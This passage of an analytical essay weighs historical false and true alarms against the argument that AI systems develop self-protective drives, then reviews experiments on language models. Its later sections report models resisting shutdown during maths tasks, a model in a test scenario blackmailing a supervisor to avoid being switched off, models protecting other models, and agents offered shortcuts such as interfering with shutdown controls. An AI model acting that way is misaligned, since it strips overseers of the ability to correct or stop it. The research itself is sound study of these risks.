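Researchers in Los Angeles County ran such a test on children with leukaemia and got the opposite result. They measured the field in many of the children's bedrooms for at least 24 hours and found no clear link between it and leukaemia, but they did find a link with the wiring. Perhaps homes near heavy wiring differ in some other way, such as being older or closer to busy roads. A defender of the original claim could reply that wiring is a better guide to exposure over a whole childhood than one day's reading. That is possible, but it makes the claim much harder to test.

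The physicist Robert Adair of Yale argued in 1991 that a power line's field is too weak to affect a cell. The field changes direction 120 times a second, which produces tiny electric forces in the body, but the jostling of molecules at body temperature produces larger ones, so a cell couldn't distinguish the field's forces from those of the molecules. The field also can't damage DNA directly, as X-rays do, because it delivers its energy in packets trillions of times too small to break a chemical bond.

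Adair's argument is general too. He tried to exclude every way a field might cause leukaemia through forces inside a cell, rather than examine each one separately. This is a better strategy than Monsanto's, which was to show that weeds were unlikely to survive glyphosate by one particular route. But Adair's argument covers only the kinds of mechanism he considered, and it can't explain away an observed pattern. At most it makes other explanations of the pattern more likely.

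Reviewers have mostly sided with Adair. Discover's *Annals of Amplification in Journalism* mentions over a hundred studies in three decades and quotes a National Academies finding of no conclusive and consistent evidence that fields in the home cause cancer. Mazur also thinks the research doesn't support a noticeable increase in leukaemia from transmission lines.

A weak association remains. Analyses that pooled the best studies in 2000 found about twice the usual rate of childhood leukaemia in homes where the average field was above roughly 0.4 microtesla, and in 2002 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed such fields as possibly carcinogenic. Few homes have fields that strong. If 1% of children live in such homes and the fields double their risk, the fields account for about one case of childhood leukaemia in 100. Nobody has shown whether the fields are responsible. The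 warning has not been borne out as a major danger, but nobody has completely refuted it.

### The bet on five metals

Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, became famous for *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which he warned that the human population was outgrowing its resources. The economist Julian Simon thought resources would become less scarce. He let anyone choose a raw material and a date more than a year away, and offered to bet that the material's price would be lower by then.

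Ehrlich accepted in 1980. As the environmental scientist Donella Meadows recounts, he and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and calculated how much of each $200 would buy. If the metals cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. The terms were generous to Ehrlich because he picked the metals and could lose no more than the value of the basket, while Simon's potential loss was unlimited.

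All five prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon $576.07. Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* gives the average fall as 36%. That fits the payment, since $1,000 in 1980 was worth about $1,600 in 1990, and 36% of $1,600 is $576. The world's population grew by 850 million, or 19%, over the same period, so population growth had not made these metals more expensive.

The result of the bet depended heavily on its dates. Our World in Data points out that nickel and chromium were only slightly cheaper in 1990 than in 1980, and that both would have risen in price if the bet had ended a year earlier. Three economists reran the wager for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and concluded that Simon had been lucky. In another analysis, he wins five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a single bet on the whole century. According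 to Econlib, which summarizes the Our World in Data figures, the five metals cost about as much in 2022 as in 1900.

If prices had a 60% chance of falling over a decade under Simon's theory and a 40% chance under Ehrlich's, someone who began undecided should give Simon's theory a 60% chance after he won the bet. It would be a mistake to count the five metals as five separate results, because a recession or a boom moves the prices of most metals together. Counting them separately would raise the figure to 88%, since 0.6<sup>5</sup> is about 7.6 times 0.4<sup>5</sup>.

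Simon's argument also lacked the kind of mechanism that critics of the AI argument demand. He held that a shortage raises prices, which gives people a reason to find new deposits, use less or invent a substitute, but he couldn't say which of these would happen for tin. Ehrlich argued just as generally that a finite supply and a growing number of buyers would lead to a higher price. Both arguments were plausible and neither named a particular mine or invention, so the lack of detail couldn't have helped anyone choose between them in 1980.

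Ehrlich at least agreed to a claim with a date, a measure and a penalty for being wrong, which nobody had done for the AI drives by 2008. But metal prices were a poor measure of what worried him. They can fall in a recession even as a resource runs down, and they are weak evidence about the famines he also predicted.

### How many alarms are false?

The best-known attempt to count false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013. The agency's 2001 report had covered only early warnings that governments wrongly ignored. Its editors had asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake, in which governments acted on a danger that wasn't real, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap, using a definition from *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human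 and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with high confidence, that the risk did not exist. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They then compared each one with the conclusions of international scientific panels, or with national reviews and journal articles if there were none. Their list sorts the cases as follows:

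| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

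Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare and that people worry about them too much. Their figures can't support the first claim. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and reports by people who had gone looking for exaggerated fears, such as those in the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. A list like this leaves out warnings that everyone accepts were right, as well as false alarms too obscure for anyone to complain about.

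The definition of a false alarm matters even more. Scientists found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism in large studies, and most of the original authors withdrew their support for the idea, yet the claim doesn't count as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. An article on the website of Cambridge Network, a business association, makes this objection and adds that the required level of confidence was Hansen and Tickner's subjective judgement. They accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently but remain confident in their main findings.

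Their definition suits a study of regulation, but someone judging warnings wants to know whether the danger was real. If we keep only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms, 88% of the warnings were right. If we add the 11 unregulated cases and treat them all as wrong, which is too harsh on some of them, the figure falls to 65%. Mazur's list gives 58%. None of these figures applies to AI drives, because the cases mostly concern products already in use and harms scientists could already measure.

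One of the four false alarms relied heavily on general theories. In early 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. Some experts believed that big flu epidemics come every 11 years. The last three had been in 1946, 1957 and 1968. These experts thought another was plausible in 1977, although an 11-year gap would have put it in 1979. Others thought that deadly strains return after 60 or 70 years, and it was almost 60 years since the epidemic of 1918. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

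President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and a study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but his committee never properly discussed this. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because of a possible link with a rare nerve disease.

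Each theory rested on a handful of past epidemics, though the theories seemed to support one another. Still, Hansen and Tickner are right that raising a false alarm isn't always foolish. If the virus had spread as experts feared, it could have killed millions. The better criticism is that officials gave too little weight to a cheaper available precaution and to some early evidence that the virus was mild.

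### What each warner could have tested

| Warner | A test that was possible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard | Fire slow neutrons at each element and look for fast ones coming out | Uranium passed in 1939, after he had given up |
| Semmelweis | Make one division wash and compare its deaths with the other's | The gap between the divisions closed |
| Wertheimer and Leeper | Measure the fields in homes and see whether the link gets stronger | It got weaker when others did this |
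| Ehrlich | Check whether metal prices had risen with population in earlier decades | It varied by decade, with little change over a century |

The two warnings that came true led to direct tests of the supposed cause. Szilard's experiment could detect the neutrons, and Semmelweis could remove whatever was on the students' hands. The other two warners relied on indirect measures. Heavy wiring can be correlated with leukaemia for reasons unrelated to magnetic fields, and the price of copper can fall for reasons unrelated to how much is left in the ground.

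Knowing the mechanism made less difference than critics of the AI argument might expect. Semmelweis was partly wrong about his mechanism but still saved lives. Ehrlich's mechanism was easy to understand, but his prediction failed. Szilard knew how a chain reaction would grow but not which element could start it. These four cases were chosen to fill four combinations, so they give no base rate for warnings of any kind.

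In Mazur's larger set, warnings that began as ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were right more often than those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings that appeared on their own did better than those that arrived amid other scares, while the amount of publicity made no difference. By this standard, an observer in 2008 should have given Yudkowsky's warning less credit because he worked for a small non-profit devoted to the issue. But the same standard would have favored Wertheimer and Leeper, who published in a scientific journal, over Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT as a journalist. Such features are useful for a first guess, before anyone has examined the argument itself.

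Omohundro's argument about AI drives is conditional, and in this respect it most resembles Szilard's. It says what would follow if a certain kind of machine existed, and leaves open whether anyone can build one. But Szilard had a complete list of candidate elements and knew what result would count as a success, while Omohundro had no list of designs and had not said what observation would settle the question for any of them. In 2008, the closest equivalent to testing beryllium would have been to test whether a small reward-learning program learned to avoid being switched off.

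## Put a probability on the argument using only what was known in 2008

An observer in 2008 had no test results but could still have put a rough probability on the argument. One way was to estimate how likely people were to build each design family and how likely each family was to show the drives. Another was to ask how much the existence of such an argument should change a person's mind. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, chosen to show how the answer depends on the inputs.

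### Three design families

Suppose the observer assigns a probability of 0.3 that the first very powerful AI will be an explicit goal-maximizer like the librarian AI, 0.4 that it will be a system that learns from human examples, and 0.3 that it will be a narrow tool like a route planner.

The argument fits goal-maximizers closely, so the observer gives them a 0.8 chance of showing the drives. The other 0.2 allows for designers who counteract the drives. A system that learns from people might pick up their wish to stay alive, or might only copy how they do their jobs, so it gets 0.3. Narrow tools get 0.05 rather than 0 because a quirk like the chess program's use of memory can resemble a drive. Multiplying each chance by its family's weight, as before, and adding the results gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.375.

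Other people could reasonably choose other weights:

| | Goal-maximizers | Learners from human examples | Narrow tools | Overall chance of the drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of showing the drives | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.05 | |
| First weights | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Fewer maximizers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| More maximizers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.575 |

People who chose these three sets of weights would agree about how each kind of machine behaves and disagree only about which kind people will build. That disagreement is enough to more than double the answer. If the chance were 0.8 for every kind of machine, all three sets of weights would give 0.8, but Omohundro's derivation supports a figure that high only for planners.

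The number that most needs work is the chance for systems that learn from people. If it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, the total under the first weights could be anywhere from 0.295 to 0.495. Doubling the chance for narrow tools adds only 0.015. Methods nobody has thought of also need a weight. If they get 20% and the other weights shrink to make room, the total lies between 30% and 50%, depending on how those methods behave.

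The whole analysis might also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the expert's argument is sound. If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand, the real risk is about one in a million. Allowing for error raises a very low estimate like this one, but it can also lower a higher estimate. If the observer is 60% sure of the three-family analysis, and would otherwise put the chance of the drives at 10%, the estimate falls from 0.375 to 0.6 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.265.

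These are the chances that a machine will show the drives. The chance that the drives lead to disaster is lower, because a machine might try to stop people from switching it off and fail. If a quarter of the machines with the drives caused serious harm, a 0.375 chance of the drives would mean about a 0.09 chance of serious harm from them.

### How much the argument should change a person's mind

The second method starts with how likely the observer thought serious danger was before hearing the argument. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes the standard behind this method, which is to judge an argument's strength by how far it should rationally change someone's beliefs. The measure is a likelihood ratio, which here is the chance that such an argument would be available and would survive criticism if the danger were real, divided by the chance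 of this if the danger were not real.

A starting credence of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19. Suppose the argument is twice as likely to appear and survive if the danger is real as if it isn't, for example 80% against 40%. The odds then become 2 to 19, or about 10%. If it is four times as likely, they become 4 to 19, or about 17%.

The factor is above one only if false alarms are harder to argue for than real ones. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (2023), the blogger dkl9 says they usually are, because even a clever person can't make a convincing case for many false claims. Anyone who finds it easy to argue convincingly for false claims is being convinced by the wrong things. But several plausible theories can support the same false alarm, as they did in the swine flu scare of 1976.

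Much of Omohundro's argument could have been made whether or not the danger was real. A planner with a goal in the outside world has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if engineers could easily train the tendency away. The existence of this conditional argument is therefore weak evidence about whether the danger is real. An observer learns more from things that could have turned out differently, such as whether critics found a fatal flaw or engineers found a cheap and reliable fix.

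By 2008 the argument had survived, but few people had attacked it. Philosophers of physics have studied the similar question of whether a theory gains support when nobody can find an alternative to it. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) holds that it can, because people won't find alternatives if there are none. But physicists may also have found none because they were not diligent or clever enough, and someone who already suspected this should mainly become more confident of it. The same reasoning applies to the AI argument's survival, since most AI researchers had paid the argument little attention.

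Experts can also miss a flaw in an argument they have good reason to check. As Ord and colleagues recount, a particle collider in the United States had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. But if those collisions had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be around to notice, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed.

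The observer should also consider who is presenting the evidence. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* imagines an arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer truthfully says that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. A buyer who can't inspect the box has to allow for any unfavourable signs the arguer left out. The Singularity Institute wasn't selling anything like this, but by 2008 its work centred on AI risk, so it was more likely to publish reasons to worry than reasons not to.

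A factor of four would be reasonable if someone had also derived the drives from a different kind of machine, such as one that follows habits, or if simple learning programs had avoided their off switches as predicted. If arguments of this form had usually failed, the factor should be close to one. In 2008 there was a good conditional argument about planners, but nobody had tested it and arguments of this form had no track record, so a factor of two is easier to defend than four.

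The starting figure of 5% also needs care, because it may already reflect the argument. In July 2008, the organizers of an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks asked participants for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median estimate of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI, and the same for extinction caused by weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. People who attend such a conference probably worry more than most, and many must already have heard the case for AI risk. An observer who started from their 5% and doubled the odds because of the argument would be counting it twice.

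### Multiplying many steps

To get from the drives to a disaster, people often list the steps in between and multiply their probabilities. The best-known example is by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released in 2021, he considered AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or research. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

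1. By 2070, people will be able to build such systems at a reasonable cost. (65%)
2. There will be strong incentives to build them. (80%)
3. It will be much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. (40%)
4. Some will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. (65%)
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power. (40%)
6. The loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future could be. (95%)

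Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%. Low and high guesses for each step give a range of about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% for all six. When Trump had done the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would do the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Someone who wins the early stages is probably a stronger candidate than people thought, so the probabilities for the later stages should rise.

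The steps to an AI disaster could be connected in a similar way. Suppose six steps each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all six is 1.6%. But suppose they all depend on whether developers can control what an AI learns to want, and there is a 50% chance that they can. If they can't, each step has a 90% chance, and if they can, each has a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all six is 0.5 × 0.9<sup>6</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or about 27%.

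People also avoid extreme probabilities, so a longer list of steps tends to produce a lower estimate. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, noted that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. He estimated the same danger both ways and got 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

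Ten steps make the problem worse. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 58% each would give about the same answer, while ten at 80% would give 11%. They replied that their steps were general enough to cover different routes, and that they had allowed for connections between them. For example, they assumed that people would build chip factories much faster than today if such AI were close. This is the right kind of defence, but a modest error repeated in every step would still change the result more than twentyfold.

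Multiplying the probabilities is correct if every step is necessary and each probability takes the earlier steps into account. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a forecasting tournament participant as saying that the best forecasters did this all the time. Trump's nomination is weak evidence against the method, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in 50, and Yudkowsky picked the case after Trump had started winning.

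Long lists can exaggerate danger too. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* gives the example of someone who divides the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. Together, these estimates imply a 63% chance of extinction within the century, even though each one sounds cautious.

A simple check is to estimate the conclusion directly and compare it with the product. In 2023, superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, reviewed Carlsmith's six steps. Their overall answer was 1%, but their median answers to the separate steps multiply to about 0.2%, as Carlsmith notes in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Part of this gap may come from using medians, because the product of medians need not equal the median of the individual products. But an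 observer whose own two answers differed fivefold would have to rethink at least one of them.

### Missing routes and repeated premises

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance of only one route to the outcome. Carlsmith called his 5% a lower bound because, for instance, someone might release an unsafe system by accident, and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The correction can be larger. If two other routes have chances of 3% and 2%, and only one of the three can happen, the total is 10%.

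Soares suggested also listing what survival requires. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, so this list also omits some routes to survival. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a related worry that asking how to avoid a catastrophe produces lower risk estimates than asking how to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

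Which routes to disaster belong in the total depends on the claim being assessed. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals at 2.6%, and the chance of disaster from people misusing AI at about 8%. Both count toward an estimate of how dangerous AI is. But a dictator using an obedient AI to seize power would not be evidence that AI systems protect themselves, so the risk of misuse shouldn't raise anyone's credence in Omohundro's argument.

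The observer could also go wrong by counting one premise several times. Omohundro set out his case in two papers and two talks. Doubling the odds for each would take the observer from 5% to 46%, even though the later versions added little new evidence. A second argument helps when it can hold even if the first fails. Ord and colleagues praise a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could make a dangerous black hole. The study's first argument is that any such black hole would quickly evaporate. Its second is that, if the first is wrong, black holes made by natural collisions would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

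If two arguments each have a 30% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, there is a 9% chance that both are flawed. If both depend on the same doubtful premise, that chance could be as high as 30%. The main texts on AI drives were closer to the second case, because they all relied on the premise that advanced AI would be something like a planner with goals in the world.

### Letting later events in

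The three-family example is probably influenced by what happened after 2008, which is hard to set aside. It gives its largest weight, 0.4, to systems that learn from human examples, which is how the leading systems of 2026 begin their training. Few people in 2008 would have singled that family out. The early writers would probably have given more weight to explicit maximizers, as in the set that yields 0.575. Hindsight therefore makes the argument look weaker here than it did then. It can also make the argument look stronger, since anyone who knows that companies now sell AI agents will be tempted to give narrow tools too little weight.

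The best protection against hindsight is to give a reason for every number and check that the reason was available in 2008. The Oxford survey qualifies, but Carlsmith's 5% doesn't, because he based it on his view of AI progress up to 2021. Someone in 2008 could still have used his method. The observer's numbers should also stay fixed once the experimental results come in, or the comparison will be worthless.

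### Believing the argument and studying it

Someone who puts a 10% probability on serious danger thinks there is probably no such danger. They might still want researchers to study it, because that decision also depends on how bad the harm would be, what the research costs and whether it would help.

Suppose the harm would cost $1 trillion, the amount in Carlsmith's fourth step, and a $10 million research programme would have a 1% chance of preventing it if the danger is real. At a 10% credence that the danger is real, the programme's expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.01 × $1 trillion = $1 billion. At 1%, the benefit is $100 million, still ten times the cost. The programme breaks even at 0.1%.

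The chance that research will help matters just as much. If nobody can study the problem properly before the machines exist, that chance might be one in 100,000 instead of one in 100. At a credence of 10%, the expected benefit would be only $1 million, so the programme wouldn't be worth its cost. Two people could therefore disagree about the research even if they thought the danger equally likely. They could also agree about the research when one thought the danger ten times as likely as the other did.

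Governments spend large sums on assessing the risk of a large asteroid impact, even though Ord and colleagues put the yearly chance at about one in a billion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies the same reasoning to AI. It considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny.

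That reply works only if people have good reasons for their probabilities. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* criticizes writers who assign a small probability to an outcome with enormous stakes, offer little new argument for it, and then rely on the resulting expected value. One such writer gives a 0.01% chance to a future with 10<sup>52</sup> happy people, which yields 10<sup>48</sup> expected lives. With stakes that large, almost any probability would justify the research, and the quality of Omohundro's argument would hardly matter.

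The case for the $10 million programme is much more secure because it doesn't depend on such stakes. The same figures would not justify drastic action. If halting AI development cost $1 trillion and was certain to prevent a harm of $1 trillion, the expected benefit at a credence of 10% would be only $100 billion. Someone who thought the harm could be far greater might still support a halt, but would need a much better argument than the one that justified the research.

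## Check the judgement against experiments on trained models

In the worked example, the observer of 2008 gave systems that learn from human examples a 0.3 chance of showing the drives. Companies have since built such systems, and researchers have tested many of them. A large language model first learns to predict human-written text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and often add reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. Omohundro never described a machine like this, so these models are a good test of his claim that the drives don't depend on the design.

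### Three routes to the same behaviour

Suppose a model is solving a list of maths problems and gets around an attempt to switch it off. At least three mechanisms could explain this:

- Reasoning from a goal: the model works out that it can't finish the list if it is off.
- Reward for finishing tasks: training has strengthened whatever gets tasks finished, so the model pushes past obstacles without considering what being off would mean.
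- Imitation: people and fictional robots fight to survive in much of what the model has read, and it continues the scene as a writer would.

Omohundro's argument relies on reasoning from a goal, but a model might also resist shutdown out of a habit of finishing tasks or by imitating stories. Researchers can try to tell these mechanisms apart by changing the situation. A model that reasons from a goal should stop resisting once staying on no longer helps, for example when it has finished its work. A model with a habit of finishing tasks should also try to get past other obstacles, such as a spending limit. If a model is imitating stories, its resistance should depend on how closely the situation resembles one. But the mechanisms can combine. Rewards for finishing tasks could give a model the goal of finishing them, and it could then reason from that goal. Tests of behaviour can make one explanation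 more likely than another, but they rarely show for certain which is right.

### Whether trained networks weigh outcomes

Researchers can now check the forecast, made in the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, that large networks would come to weigh outcomes and divide their resources accordingly.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights on outcomes. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the function gives each outcome an average utility and a variance. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the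 one with the higher average about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. The largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate an outcome's utility from the activity inside a network, and these estimates were more accurate for larger models.

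They also tested whether models value things as a means to an end. In 20 short scenarios, each starting situation had some chance of leading to a good or a bad ending. Larger models valued the starting situations roughly according to their likely endings. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic chances with unrealistic ones, so it seems to depend on what the models know about cause and effect.

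The results for the drives were mixed. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, as Omohundro's argument about protecting goals implies. But they also tended to dislike outcomes that would give AIs coercive power, and more strongly than smaller models did. These findings come from the models' answers to questions, and Mazeika and colleagues didn't claim that any model resisted a change to its values. Models' utilities also became more alike as the models grew. The researchers suspect that overlapping training text caused this. If so, imitation may explain much of the pattern.

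The preferences a model gives on a questionnaire may have no effect on what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the preference test on seven models and found the choices consistent, since utilities fitted to some choices predicted 94% of the others. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which was one the model had ranked high or low. Three other models, which were not told what the sponsor had promised, compared the entries.

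Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (margin of error 48.7% to 53.6%), so the promise made no detectable difference. As a control, Zhou and Ackerman kept the promise the same and added a plea about the importance of good work to some prompts. Entries with the plea won 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognize it.

The result may mean that the preferences don't motivate the models at all, or that training has taught them to do a job equally well whoever benefits, as most customers would want. Zhou and Ackerman did find that some consequences matter. When winning would fund something harmful, entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. This may be a mild form of the refusals that developers train into their models.

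Other critics doubt that a model has a single set of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, standard theories of a single noisy ranking predict that it will pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. One model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

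A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models pick up such mixtures from the millions of people who wrote their training text. If so, some models resemble a crowd more than an agent with one goal. But some models also needed several rankings for city populations, which are a matter of fact, so part of the inconsistency may come from patchy knowledge. One of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas.

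Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, also concluded that no single utility function captures models' answers. But they asked models to estimate what a person would pay for things, which is weaker evidence about the models' own goals. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) offers some support for the other side. It reports that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty predict its actions much better than its stated preferences do. A model could therefore have something like a utility function that a questionnaire would miss.

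Yudkowsky was right that large networks would come to rank outcomes fairly consistently, at least when asked to choose. He also forecast that they would use these rankings to divide their effort, but there is much less evidence for that.

### Resistance to being switched off

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran the best-known test of self-protection. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would switch them off (Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

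When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5's rate of resisting shutdown fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's fell only to 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment designed to find the cause. The investigators ran each version 1,000 times on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure:

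| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| It may get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown will come only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. The investigators concluded that the models had resisted because they didn't know which instruction took priority. A model with a strong wish to survive should have resisted most when it faced being wiped. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that it sometimes thought the shutdown was part of the puzzle. It considered this possibility in 89% of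 the runs in which it had the simple warning but failed to comply.

Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's version of the test. Small differences in wording matter a lot, and a user can't foresee every conflict between a task and a shutdown.

A commenter on the study objected that the models had still reasoned as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, because they recognized that staying on would help with the task but gave more weight to a clear instruction. An investigator replied that the results show only a narrow tendency to protect the task at hand, and are no evidence that training makes models seek survival in general. The commenter answered that the original argument required only that narrow tendency.

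The commenter is right about Omohundro, whose chess robot needed no survival instinct. A model that resists shutdown mid-task and complies at the end behaves much as he would have expected. But a habit of finishing tasks, learned from rewards, would produce the same pattern without any reasoning about being shut down. Omohundro also expected the drives to be hard to counteract, but here a few sentences were enough.

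Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that this gives little reason to expect resistance during a catastrophe. The maths test was a single task that involved no serious harm, and once the models had instructions to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen models. These are good reasons not to infer too much about catastrophes, but they are weaker objections to the claim that the tendency exists.

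The test that drew the most public attention is described in the 2025 system card for Claude 4, the report Anthropic released with the model. The model read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The model could have been reasoning from a goal, but the emails also supplied a threat, a deadline and a secret, as a thriller would. A model that was only continuing the story might have done the same.

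Fortune (2026) reported in April that researchers at the University of California had found that models would act to preserve other models. Imitation is an even more natural explanation for this result. The researchers suggested that the models might have learned the behaviour from human data, since people protect their families and even strangers. Omohundro's derivation doesn't predict it unless the other machine is useful, because a machine whose only goal is to finish its own task has no other obvious reason to protect another one.

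*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes testing models without dramatic scenes, by looking for logical inconsistencies in their decisions. For example, a model might recommend replacing outdated software in general but recommend against it when the model itself is the outdated software.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) studied what agents do when nobody threatens them or hands them a secret. The researchers gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget or finishing an analysis before a computer shuts down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team or interfering with the shutdown controls. Each model attempted eight versions of every task three times each, for a total of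 1,680 runs.

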